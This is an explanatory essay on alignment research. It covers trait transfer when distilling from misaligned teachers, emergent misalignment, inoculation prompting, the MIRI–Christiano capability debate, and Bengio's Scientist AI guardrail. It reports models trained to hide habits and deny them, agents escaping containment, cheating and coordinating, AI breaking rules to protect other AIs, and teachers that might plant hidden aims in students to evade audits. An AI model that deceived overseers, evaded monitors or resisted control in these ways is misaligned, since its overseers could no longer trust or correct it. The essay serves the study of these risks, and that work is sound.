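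More automated research won't remove this difficulty by itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced all ten and carried over to tests the agents had never seen. But the researchers chose these behaviours because public benchmarks measure them. They class eliciting latent knowledge as hard to supervise, meaning that people checking an automated researcher's work could miss its mistakes.

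Even after training a secret into a model, researchers can't be fully sure what it knows. The open models that learned about fictional people answered most direct questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations may not encode the facts very strongly. When the oracle fails to name someone's favourite food, they can't tell whether it missed the answer or the activations didn't contain it.

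## What a student model inherits from a misaligned teacher

Developers could also take Christiano's objective literally by building the unaligned agent, collecting its answers to useful questions and training another model on them, hoping that this student learns the agent's skill but not its aims. The amplification loop also uses this kind of training, called distillation, but its teacher is a person working with copies of a model that is supposed to be safe, so a student that copies the teacher closely does what its makers want. Close copying is dangerous when the teacher is misaligned, because the student may learn the teacher's aims too.

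In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) of Redwood Research argue that developers could gain from distilling a capable model they don't trust into a weaker one, whether or not the student inherits the teacher's bad aims. If it doesn't inherit them, the developers have a more capable model that they can trust. If it does, it may be too weak to hide them, and testers who catch it learn something about the teacher. The researchers call this the distillation double bind. The plan fails if the student inherits both the aims and enough skill to conceal them. Its success therefore depends on what passes from teacher to student, and the first results on that were surprising.

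### A favourite animal in a list of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their main experiment on open models:

1. The researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and ask it to continue a list of three-digit numbers.
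2. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. They take the same model without the instruction and train it on these replies.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain the animal's name.

When the animal was a wolf, a Qwen model with seven billion weights named it in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The preference for some animals, such as the dolphin, didn't pass on at all. Cloud and colleagues had also used misaligned teachers, and their students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning. The effect largely disappeared when, as a control, they paired teachers with students from other model families. It still occurred between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share their initial weights but had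 different later training.

A theorem in the original study explains why initial weights might matter. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step d that strengthens a trait. The step also slightly changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated data, by about Jd, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student that takes one step of gradient descent to match those outputs moves its own weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between the two moves is

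d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This is a square, so it can't be negative. Whatever the data is about, the student's small step therefore either goes partly in the teacher's direction or has no component along it. Since moving in the teacher's direction strengthened the trait, the student's step can't weaken it.

For example, one weight might affect both how often a network writes the digit 7 and how often it praises cats. Training the teacher to praise cats raises this weight, so the teacher also writes a few more 7s. Training the student to match the 7s raises the same weight, so the student begins to praise cats. In a network with different initial weights, the number of 7s may depend on a weight that doesn't affect how often the network praises cats.

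*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the student's first step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence that the overlap lasts beyond the first step, but this evidence comes from networks that classify handwritten digits. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the teacher in the number experiment has the same weights as the student and a different instruction.

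*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation that covers this case. An instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, its students acquired almost none of the trait. They also tried steering a model directly toward each of 16 animals. Four, including raccoons and giraffes, never appeared in its answers, and none of the four passed to a student.

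### Whether a different student is enough

If transfer required shared weights, developers could avoid it by choosing a student from another family. Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile in any case. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training named them in 12.9% with no system prompt.

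*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found otherwise on both points. It reports transfer when training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, and much weaker transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and among those the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

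Part of the signal came from how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences in which each number appeared as often as in the teacher's output. In Pythia, these passed on 40 to 92% as much of the preference as the real sequences, and in a larger model 5 to 36%. This is hard to reconcile with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argued that the models must share initial weights and that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Using an unrelated student therefore lowers the risk, but a developer couldn't count on it to remove the risk.

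### Teachers that give harmful advice

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used teachers with a more serious fault. They trained models to answer badly in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then used them to teach fresh copies of the original model on harmless questions. An AI judge removed misaligned answers from the teachers' output. In tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 57.6% for students trained to copy the filtered answers.

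Filtering can't solve the problem by itself, since in one version the student wrote the answers and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given to each word. These students reached 67.2%. In a similar test with another model, deleting the student's misaligned answers before each update gave about the same result.

The choice of questions made a large difference. When the students trained on mathematics problems, they gave misaligned answers only about 25 to 32% of the time, depending on the method, even though they saw six times as many examples. A solution to an equation leaves less room for the teacher's habits than a summary or a piece of advice, which can be worded in many ways. This is encouraging for anyone who wants only the mathematics, but even 25% is well above the students' rate before training.

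Learning from an aligned teacher also brought misaligned students almost back to the original model's level. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training made this easier.

### Insecure code and its side effects

In these experiments the student's data contained no harmful content. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o on data that contained a little. The data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the data. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to a set of open questions were misaligned, and 65%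 were when the questions resembled coding tasks.

Models stayed aligned in two controls. One trained them on secure code, and the other on the same flawed code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The flawed code was identical, so the difference in behavior must have come from what the request implied about whoever was answering. But Dubiński and colleagues later found some misalignment in the second control. GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question had a similar classroom framing, and almost never otherwise.

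*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the same effect outside code, with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for distillation, because a filter is most likely to miss subtle errors.

Researchers disagree about why training on narrow bad data makes models broadly misaligned. One account is that models learn many characters from their training text, and the narrow data strengthens the villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found directions in models' activations linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. When they strengthened a single direction in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. The web pages that best matched these directions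 told stories about villains and domination. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a related finding, that being bad in general is a more stable solution than being bad only at code and gives a lower loss, so gradient descent would tend to find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations from before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly, which also suggests that much of the pattern was already there.

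*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), however, objects to treating models as people and seeks an explanation in how similar the training data and test questions appear to the original model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and suggests that it may come partly from quirks of the datasets and tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that this rate can mix up misalignment with a general loss of ability. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution. The difference between the flawed code and its controls is harder to dismiss, because Betley and colleagues scored all of those models the same way.

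### Naming the trait during training

The classroom control suggests that trainers can keep a model from becoming broadly bad by adding a request for flawed code themselves. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on the insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the prompt after training, the models very rarely showed broadly bad behaviour. The prompt already makes a model more likely to behave badly, so training does less to make bad behaviour the default.

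The models had still learned the misaligned behavior, because the prompt "You are evil" brought it back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could also bring it back, including one that told the model to be truth-seeking. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers fitting Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When they asked the model for its name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to close to zero in most runs. The rate rose to nearly 100% when they put that sentence back in the prompt, and the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also often triggered the answer.

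The remedy also needs a prompt that works. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better it suppresses the trait afterwards, so trainers can compare prompts before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts brought out little bad behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused to comply.

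Inoculation has worked better in real development. Anthropic found that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its production reinforcement learning, and has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues think this is partly because the model there trains on its own outputs. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt later triggered wider misalignment in 11.6% of answers if GPT-4.1 had written the training data itself, and in 21.6% if another model had. In ordinary distillation the teacher writes the data, which is the less favourable case. Including the writer's reasoning in the data helped a good deal in a similar test, apparently because the reasoning gave an innocent explanation for the false answers, which a misaligned teacher's reasoning might not do.

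### Leaving an ability behind

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to separate two abilities, rather than a skill and an aim. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then trained it to make useless predictions in Korean while keeping its English. This kind of training, called unlearning, mostly hides an ability, and a little more training on Korean text brought the model's Korean back.

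The researchers then trained a new, randomly initialized network to reproduce the outputs of the model that had unlearned Korean. The new network learned English but relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. The same approach worked when they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division.

Starting the student from random weights was essential. In another test, the researchers trained the original bilingual model to match an English-only model until the two models' outputs were practically the same, but it still relearned Korean quickly. Two models can behave alike while one keeps an ability the other lacks, and copying the behaviour into a randomly initialised network does not transfer that ability.

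Starting again from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + αβ · random noise

The number α sets how much of the old network they erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method made relearning about as hard as retraining from scratch on filtered data did, with 60 to 80% of the compute. With a larger model and knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons, the method also made relearning harder, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of text their budget allowed them to distil on.

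Developers can't leave a bad aim behind in the same way if they haven't identified it. Lee and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove, had examples of it, and suppressed it in the teacher before training the student. An aim could also affect answers on every subject, whereas Korean has little effect on how a model writes English.

### Measuring skill and trait in one student

Askin and colleagues' main results concern misalignment rather than skill. Prasanna and colleagues measured a skill and an unwanted trait together, though the trait was again a favourite animal. Their teacher, a Qwen model instructed to love owls, wolves or elephants, was better at mathematics than the student, a Llama model. The teacher answered ordinary chat requests and olympiad problems, and the researchers removed every answer that mentioned the animal. They included the chat requests because mathematics alone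 transmitted the preference too weakly to study.

They then tried several ways to keep the mathematics and lose the animal:

| What the student trained on | Named the animal | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, once each | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, 16 times each | 2% | About the same |
| Reworded questions, original answers | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded a section at a time | 11% | 73% |
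| Answers reworded all at once | 5% | 53% |

Repeating a few examples worked best at limiting what the student picked up. The researchers suspect that the student memorises particular wordings and so learns less of the faint pattern shared by all the examples, but they aren't sure this would hold for more complicated traits. Tang and colleagues give a reason for doubt, having found that when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities, a few hundred texts used repeatedly passed on about 90% as much of the preference as 20,000 different ones.

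Inoculation also preserved the mathematics. A prompt about loving owls suppressed a preference for owls far better than one about loving animals in general, but a developer who doesn't know the teacher's preference couldn't write such a specific prompt.

Prasanna and colleagues considered using teachers with emergent misalignment, but the ones they trained became too bad at mathematics to teach it. So these experiments still haven't tested the most important kind of teacher, one that is both skilled and broadly misaligned.

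### When the student gives the teacher away

The same researchers tested the other half of the double bind with 14 Llama models, each trained to have a hidden habit and to deny it. One subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Using these models as teachers, the researchers trained the ordinary Llama model on each one's answers to everyday requests, then questioned the resulting students. Under the most direct questioning, the teachers admitted their habits 22% of the time, and the students 65% of the time at the point in training when they did so most often. For some habits, the students' rate rose and then fell during training, which the researchers attribute to the student learning the habit first and the denial later.

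One habit was to become increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Each training example contained only one reply, so none could show this, yet students described the habit in over 80% of their answers. Removing all the examples that displayed a habit didn't significantly change the results. As a check, a teacher with no hidden habit produced almost no false admissions for 12 of the 14 habits.

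The method worked much less well with a smaller Llama model as the student, which admitted the habits only 18% of the time, less often than the teachers did. Prasanna and colleagues now propose distilling a suspect model into an earlier version of itself, from before its reinforcement learning. They concede that this plan is weaker, because the earlier version of a very capable model may already be able to fool testers. The two halves of the double bind also call for different students, since shared weights help to expose a bad trait but are better avoided by someone who wants only the skill.

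### From a trait to a long-term goal

Most of the traits in these experiments show up in the answers to a few questions, as when a student names an owl, gives bad medical advice or admits to a habit. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that naming an owl may not reflect a preference, since training could just have made the word more likely to come up. A long-term goal would appear in a series of choices that change with the circumstances. Nobody has yet tested whether such a goal can pass from teacher to student.

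The existing results are mixed on whether a student would inherit a misaligned teacher's goals. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, a trait passed on only if a single steering vector could produce it, and one vector might not be enough to produce a goal that guides behaviour in many situations. However, some of the hidden habits were fairly complicated, and they passed easily between models with nearly the same weights.

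To show that a student can learn a teacher's skill without inheriting its goal, researchers would need a teacher that pursues the goal over many steps, tries another way when blocked, and is better than the student at something useful. They would have to watch the student through long tasks, including some in which it seemed to be unobserved. Ordinary tests may not be enough, because the models that Dubiński and colleagues studied passed them and misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training. Researchers would also have to retest the student after further training, in case it had inherited a goal that it was still too weak to act on. Comparing it with a second student, taught by an equally skilled teacher without the goal, would show how much of any bad behaviour came from the goal.

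Even then, the teacher might not behave like the ones in today's experiments. The teacher in the number experiment passed on its favourite animal without any reason to influence the student, but Prasanna and colleagues warn that a model able to hide messages in its outputs could deliberately plant its aims in a student, or leave out the traces that would expose it. They also report that no test model yet evades audits reliably by strategy, so researchers can't test this.

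## Whether capability and intention come as a package

Distillation and every other method of decoupling can separate a skill from a bad aim only if the skill can exist without that aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubt that it can. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that in their view abilities and intentions "could come as a package", because a mind becomes smart only by developing its intelligence to serve some goal. If so, a developer who removed a capable agent's intentions would have nothing useful left. Christiano said he was mostly working on other obstacles to decoupling, so his research could overcome all of them and still fail because of this one.

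Yudkowsky's own version is more cautious. In September 2021 he debated it in written chats with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who thought AI might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky answered that his model of intelligence ruled out very little. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, someone could write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. His claim was about what today's methods are likely to find first. A machine that can drive red cars but not blue ones is possible in principle, but training a good driver of red cars will also produce a driver of blue cars. Shah (2022), summarizing the debate, likewise ties the argument to the simplest way of getting plans that could change the world.

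The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Solving a hard problem means searching a great many possibilities for one that works.
2. The same search works whatever end it serves.
3. Nobody can consider every possibility, so a good searcher has to learn what is worth thinking about, and that depends on what the search is for.
4. A system that can solve hard problems therefore already has most of the machinery of an agent.

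Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time of the debate, make a similar argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training that rewards success on hard tasks also rewards getting around obstacles, and that an AI that reliably does this behaves as though it wants the result.

### Designing an experiment

One of Yudkowsky's examples was science, which requires thinking up experiments. He called this a search for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses.

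Suppose a new disease is killing potato plants, and a biologist thinks it equally likely to spread through the soil or through the air. The value of an experiment is the amount by which it can be expected to reduce the biologist's uncertainty. If the result will point to the right explanation with probability p, whichever explanation that is, the gain in bits is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

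A perfect experiment would gain 1 bit and a useless one 0. With invented probabilities, three possible experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Probability of pointing the right way | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Cover some plants in an infected bed with thin cloth | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| Grow healthy plants in separate pots beside infected ones | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Release the disease on a thousand farms and track it | 99% | 0.92 bits |

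A search that scores experiments only by information will select infecting a thousand farms. This requires no ill will, since that experiment is the most informative of the three. Yudkowsky made the same point with an imaginary time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any strong enough search for paperclips will find it. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* also attributes the problem to the difficulty of the search, and notes that it arises even for an oracle that only outputs plans.

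The biologist may not need a search, because the experiment with pots is in any textbook and remembering it takes almost no search. Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex recognises objects without searching for high-scoring results, and he thought mathematics might be closer to pattern recognition than to running a company. Yudkowsky agreed about the visual cortex but added that no animal consists only of one. He also allowed that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge stock of memorised patterns with a deep search. AI systems have since proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but he had said in advance that his view permitted this, so it counts only a little against his view. Hard problems do seem to need search when they are unlike any that people have solved before, but nobody knows how much useful work falls outside that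 class.

The table illustrates the second step. If someone replaces its last column with the number of farms the experimenter will control afterwards, the same procedure will look for a way to seize farms. Yudkowsky considered a planner that solves only hypothetical problems and never acts. Anyone who describes the real world to it as a hypothetical will get a plan for the real world. He called it "only one line of outer shell command away" from a dangerous agent, though he granted that it would be noticeably less dangerous.

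But changing the score isn't enough to make the search seize farms. It would also need information about farmers, banks and the police, which a model trained only on plants lacks. Ngo hoped that training could leave gaps like this. He imagined a system that is excellent at experiments lasting a few days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky thought such limits were worth having but unreliable. As he recalled, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) had worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo replied that a tenfold increase didn't surprise him.

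### Choosing what to think about

The third step poses a problem for Christiano's toy example of decoupling. In that example, replacing the system's last stage, which looks for a way to get its reward button pressed, was supposed to leave all its knowledge intact.

The toy example makes decoupling look easier than it is, because there are endless facts the system could derive, and a capable reasoner has to choose which to derive next. If training rewarded only the button, the system will have learned to choose facts that bear on the button. It might know a great deal about the guards' schedules and nothing about whether the potatoes are safe to eat. If the developers removed only the last stage, the earlier stages would still follow the old goal. If they also removed that goal's influence on the earlier stages, the system might derive almost nothing worth knowing.

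The best answer is probably that a question can guide thought as well as a reward can. When the biologist asks how the disease spreads, the question determines which facts are relevant, and the thinking can stop once there is an answer. MIRI's researchers would still be right that intelligence develops in the service of some end, but answering a question is a much narrower end than controlling the world's farms. This argument does not establish that gradient descent would find a system guided by questions before it found one that has a lasting aim and answers questions because doing so serves that aim.

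This weakens the argument's conclusion without refuting it. A system that could design difficult experiments would know what causes what, be able to search for a cause with a given effect, and have some way of directing its attention. It might lack a lasting aim and a means of acting. Yudkowsky worries that those are the easiest parts to add, and that training may add them even if no one asks for them.

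Ngo doubted this last point. He argued that people seek power partly because their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete within a tribe, while an AI that trains on mathematics gets far less practice at either. Yudkowsky replied that people never evolved to build nuclear power stations, yet selection for chipping flint and outwitting neighbours produced abilities that also worked for nuclear physics. This is good evidence that abilities carry over to new domains, but weaker evidence that aims do. Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the solution. Yudkowsky answered that a designer of tiny machines that spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

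### Search and the end it serves

Christiano can accept that a useful system has to search. His decoupled reasoner still searches, and he can allow that as long as the search serves an acceptable end. He told Filan that he wants to stamp out the desires in an AI that don't help people get what they want, or at the very least those that involve killing everyone.

Everything then depends on being able to choose the AI's goal. In July 2022, Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that nobody knows how to do this for a system whose abilities are growing quickly. His example was an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simple target, since it is only carbon atoms in a regular lattice, but he expected that an AI trained to make it would pursue something else once it became capable enough. Telling the truth is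 a harder target because it involves the operators' state of mind, and because someone has to decide which ways of translating the AI's foreign concepts count as manipulation. On this view, training an honest reporter is at least as hard as giving an AI any other chosen goal.

Soares fears a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly begin to work in many new areas but whatever kept it aligned does not. A reporter trained alongside the system might then lose track of it. He compares this to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolved. A scientist might decode the visual cortex and feel in control until the primates invented a language and started to think about topology. The new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most of what people know comes from culture and textbooks instead of their genes. If the reporter became capable enough to keep up, someone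 would also have to keep it honest.

Soares also applied the package argument to Eric Drexler's proposal to divide the work among many narrow AI services, none of which has goals about the future. He expected that either the services would miss "the heart of intelligence" and be of little use, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to need aligning.

Soares wrote these criticisms as conversations with imaginary researchers, and admitted that he might be misrepresenting the real ones. Some of them replied. A researcher who worked on latent knowledge said that the project was never meant to deal with a sharp left turn, and needed answers only to the narrow questions that show whether an action would turn out well. Christiano said he looks for concrete cases in which a plan fails, and hadn't yet found a sharp left turn to be a common bottleneck in them. Ngo thought Soares's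 picture was perhaps 20% likely. Another commenter thought that developers will have more chance to steer an AI if it begins to reason about consequences while it still gets most of its ability from gradient descent. Much of the dispute seems to depend on this point, and neither side had more than analogies to support its view.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano put the chance of finding a good algorithm at about 50-50, meaning one that is much like deep learning, is competitive with it, and doesn't lead to an AI killing everyone. He described MIRI's researchers as very pessimistic about aligning anything that resembles current deep learning. They also doubted that anyone would implement a complicated safe algorithm correctly on the first try when an easier, dangerous one was available.

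In June 2022 Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Three of the disagreements are relevant here. He expected AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it was able to take over. He thought systems trained to imitate human thinking might have roughly an even chance of being competitive when AI transforms the economy. He also thought checking research was much easier than producing it in almost every field.

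These arguments give reasons to think that a lot of useful work can be done below the highest levels of capability, though they don't refute the claim that abilities and intentions come together at those levels. Christiano had told Filan that one to five years would probably pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, and guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. Weaker systems might do much of the work in five years, but would hardly have time to help in a month.

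### The theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

The environment is a finite set of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, and a world model is an approximation of them. The agent can see the whole state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions. Each goal it receives is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

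One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If a competent robot goes straight to the engineer, an observer learns that a repair was probably less likely to work. A single choice gives only a comparison, but a series of choices can give a number. A simplified version of the procedure runs as follows:

1. The observer wants to know how often a tug on a certain lever frees the machine. The true figure is 70%.
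2. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. The lever works at most k times in 100 tugs, or it works more than k times. The robot must commit itself at the start by moving left for "at most" or right for "more".
3. When k is 20, a perfect robot moves right, since the lever will almost certainly work more than 20 times. When k is 90 it moves left.
4. The observer repeats the question with other values of k. The robot changes direction at k = 70, which reveals the 70%.

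An imperfect robot will change direction at slightly the wrong place. The theorem limits the error in the recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the lever, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and at most 0.007 when n = 10,001. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, has an error of at most 0.02 when n = 10,001. An agent that can carry out very long plans must therefore know its environment accurately, even if it often fails.

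The limit is much looser for rare events, relative to their true probability. If an action causes a disaster once in 10,000 times, the permitted error with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is about fifteen times the true probability, so a capable agent might never have learned that the disaster was possible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent interested only in the immediate result of its next action need not reveal any model. Its choices show which action is better, but not how likely either is to work.

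In experiments, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem suggests. The method still worked for agents that were well short of the theorem's definition of competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and finds that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

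### Recovering a model from an agent and learning it without one

The theorem in the original paper proves that a capable agent must have knowledge. The package argument needs the converse, that anything with enough knowledge must be close to an agent, so the theorem doesn't support MIRI's position, although the paper's title may seem to. A table of transition probabilities contains everything the theorem recovers but has no intentions. At least one kind of knowledge can therefore exist without intentions, which is evidence against the strongest version of the view Christiano described.

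MIRI's researchers have a good reply, however. The transition probabilities of chess are trivial, since the rules determine what each move does. A child can know all of them and still lose every game. A master also knows which of an astronomical number of move sequences are good, and people would want that kind of knowledge from an unaligned agent. A table of transition probabilities doesn't list the good sequences, so someone has to search for them.

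The procedure is also a poor way to get knowledge out of an agent that nobody trusts. Developers would first have to build the agent, which is what decoupling was meant to avoid. They would then have to rely on it to pursue the goals they gave it, as the proof assumes. An agent with an aim of its own could move left or right to mislead them. The procedure would also take an immense amount of work, because a world with a million states and ten actions has ten trillion transition probabilities, and each takes several questions.

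The goals also have to refer to the right things. To learn whether a plan would keep the diamond in its building, the owners would have to offer the agent a choice between futures where the diamond is really there and futures where it isn't. An agent that had learned to think in terms of camera footage would interpret this as a choice between two kinds of footage. Richens and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on what the states are, so their theorem doesn't cover cases of ontology mismatch.

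This relates to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. An observer who knows an agent's goal can work out its beliefs from its behaviour, and one who knows its beliefs can work out something about its goal. With a suspect AI, developers know neither for certain. Learning a world model directly would avoid this problem, because developers wouldn't have to infer the model from the behaviour of an agent whose goal is uncertain. The theorem doesn't settle whether a model learned this way would be as good as an agent's.

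### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes to learn the model directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out his plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not act. One part forms theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system's main uses would be to help scientists, act as a guardrail for AI agents, and help researchers build smarter AI more safely.

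Used as a guardrail, the predictor would assess an agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely effects of installing it, and other controls could stop the patch if the probability of harm were too high. In the potato example, a predictor could estimate how informative each experiment would be and how it would affect the farms, and the biologist would choose which to run.

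Training could still turn a predictor into something like an agent. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing. A published forecast of 10% would change nothing, but a forecast of 95% would make customers panic and raise the chance of failure to 95%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but a common measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, averages 0.33 for the first and 0.20 for the second. A predictor trained on the results of its own published forecasts would therefore learn to start bank runs, even if it was trained only for accuracy.

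Bengio's answer is consequence-invariant training, as *AI Safety* calls it, which requires that the loss not depend on what the predictor's outputs cause. One way to do this is to score the predictor only on data its answers couldn't have affected. Another is to ask it what would happen to the bank if nobody read the forecast. In both cases, the predictor can't improve its score by starting a bank run.

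Scientist AI would also treat its training text as evidence that someone wrote it. "The bank is sound" and "the manager wrote that the bank is sound" would be separate statements, and a predictor could consider the second certain and the first doubtful. An ordinary language model instead learns to continue what people write, and *AI Safety* suggests that it may pick up human drives in the process. This could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so didn't help with the tasks their users had set.

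This gives the predictor a clear way to distinguish a fact from what people say about it. It doesn't guarantee that the predictor will use statements of fact correctly where nobody can check them. The training data contains much that people wrote and far fewer facts established beyond doubt. Friedl and colleagues extend their 2026 theorem about feedback to Scientist AI. If a guardrail reported what people would believe about a patch, it would approve patches that fool people.

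### Developments in 2026

Bengio founded an organisation, LawZero, to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues separately that the predictor would be accurate and that it would be safe. The argument for accuracy rests partly on assumptions about what statements mean, and an ontology mismatch could undermine those assumptions. The argument for safety combines consequence-invariance with a guardrail to bound the risk. Part of the argument concerns how rare dangerous predictors are among those that training might produce. The paper also discusses what could falsify the argument and what conditions a concrete design would have to meet.

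Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented this in July as a formal safety case for an AI that watches, judges and blocks other models. By September, *AI Safety* treated it as one layer among several, alongside independent verification and operational controls. This retreat from relying on the predictor alone is sensible, but it also means that the agents remain in use and the predictor has to anticipate what they will do.

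In the same month, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together toward goals that nobody had specified. These incidents are a strong reason to want an alternative to agents. They are weaker evidence about whether one is possible, because developers had built these systems to act, and Yudkowsky and Bengio would both have expected trouble from such systems.

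### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. It lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carries out the one most likely to succeed. This is Yudkowsky's hypothetical planner again, and Bengio's training method doesn't prevent it, because the goal is in the program, not the predictor. A company could do this for profit, or a thief with stolen weights.

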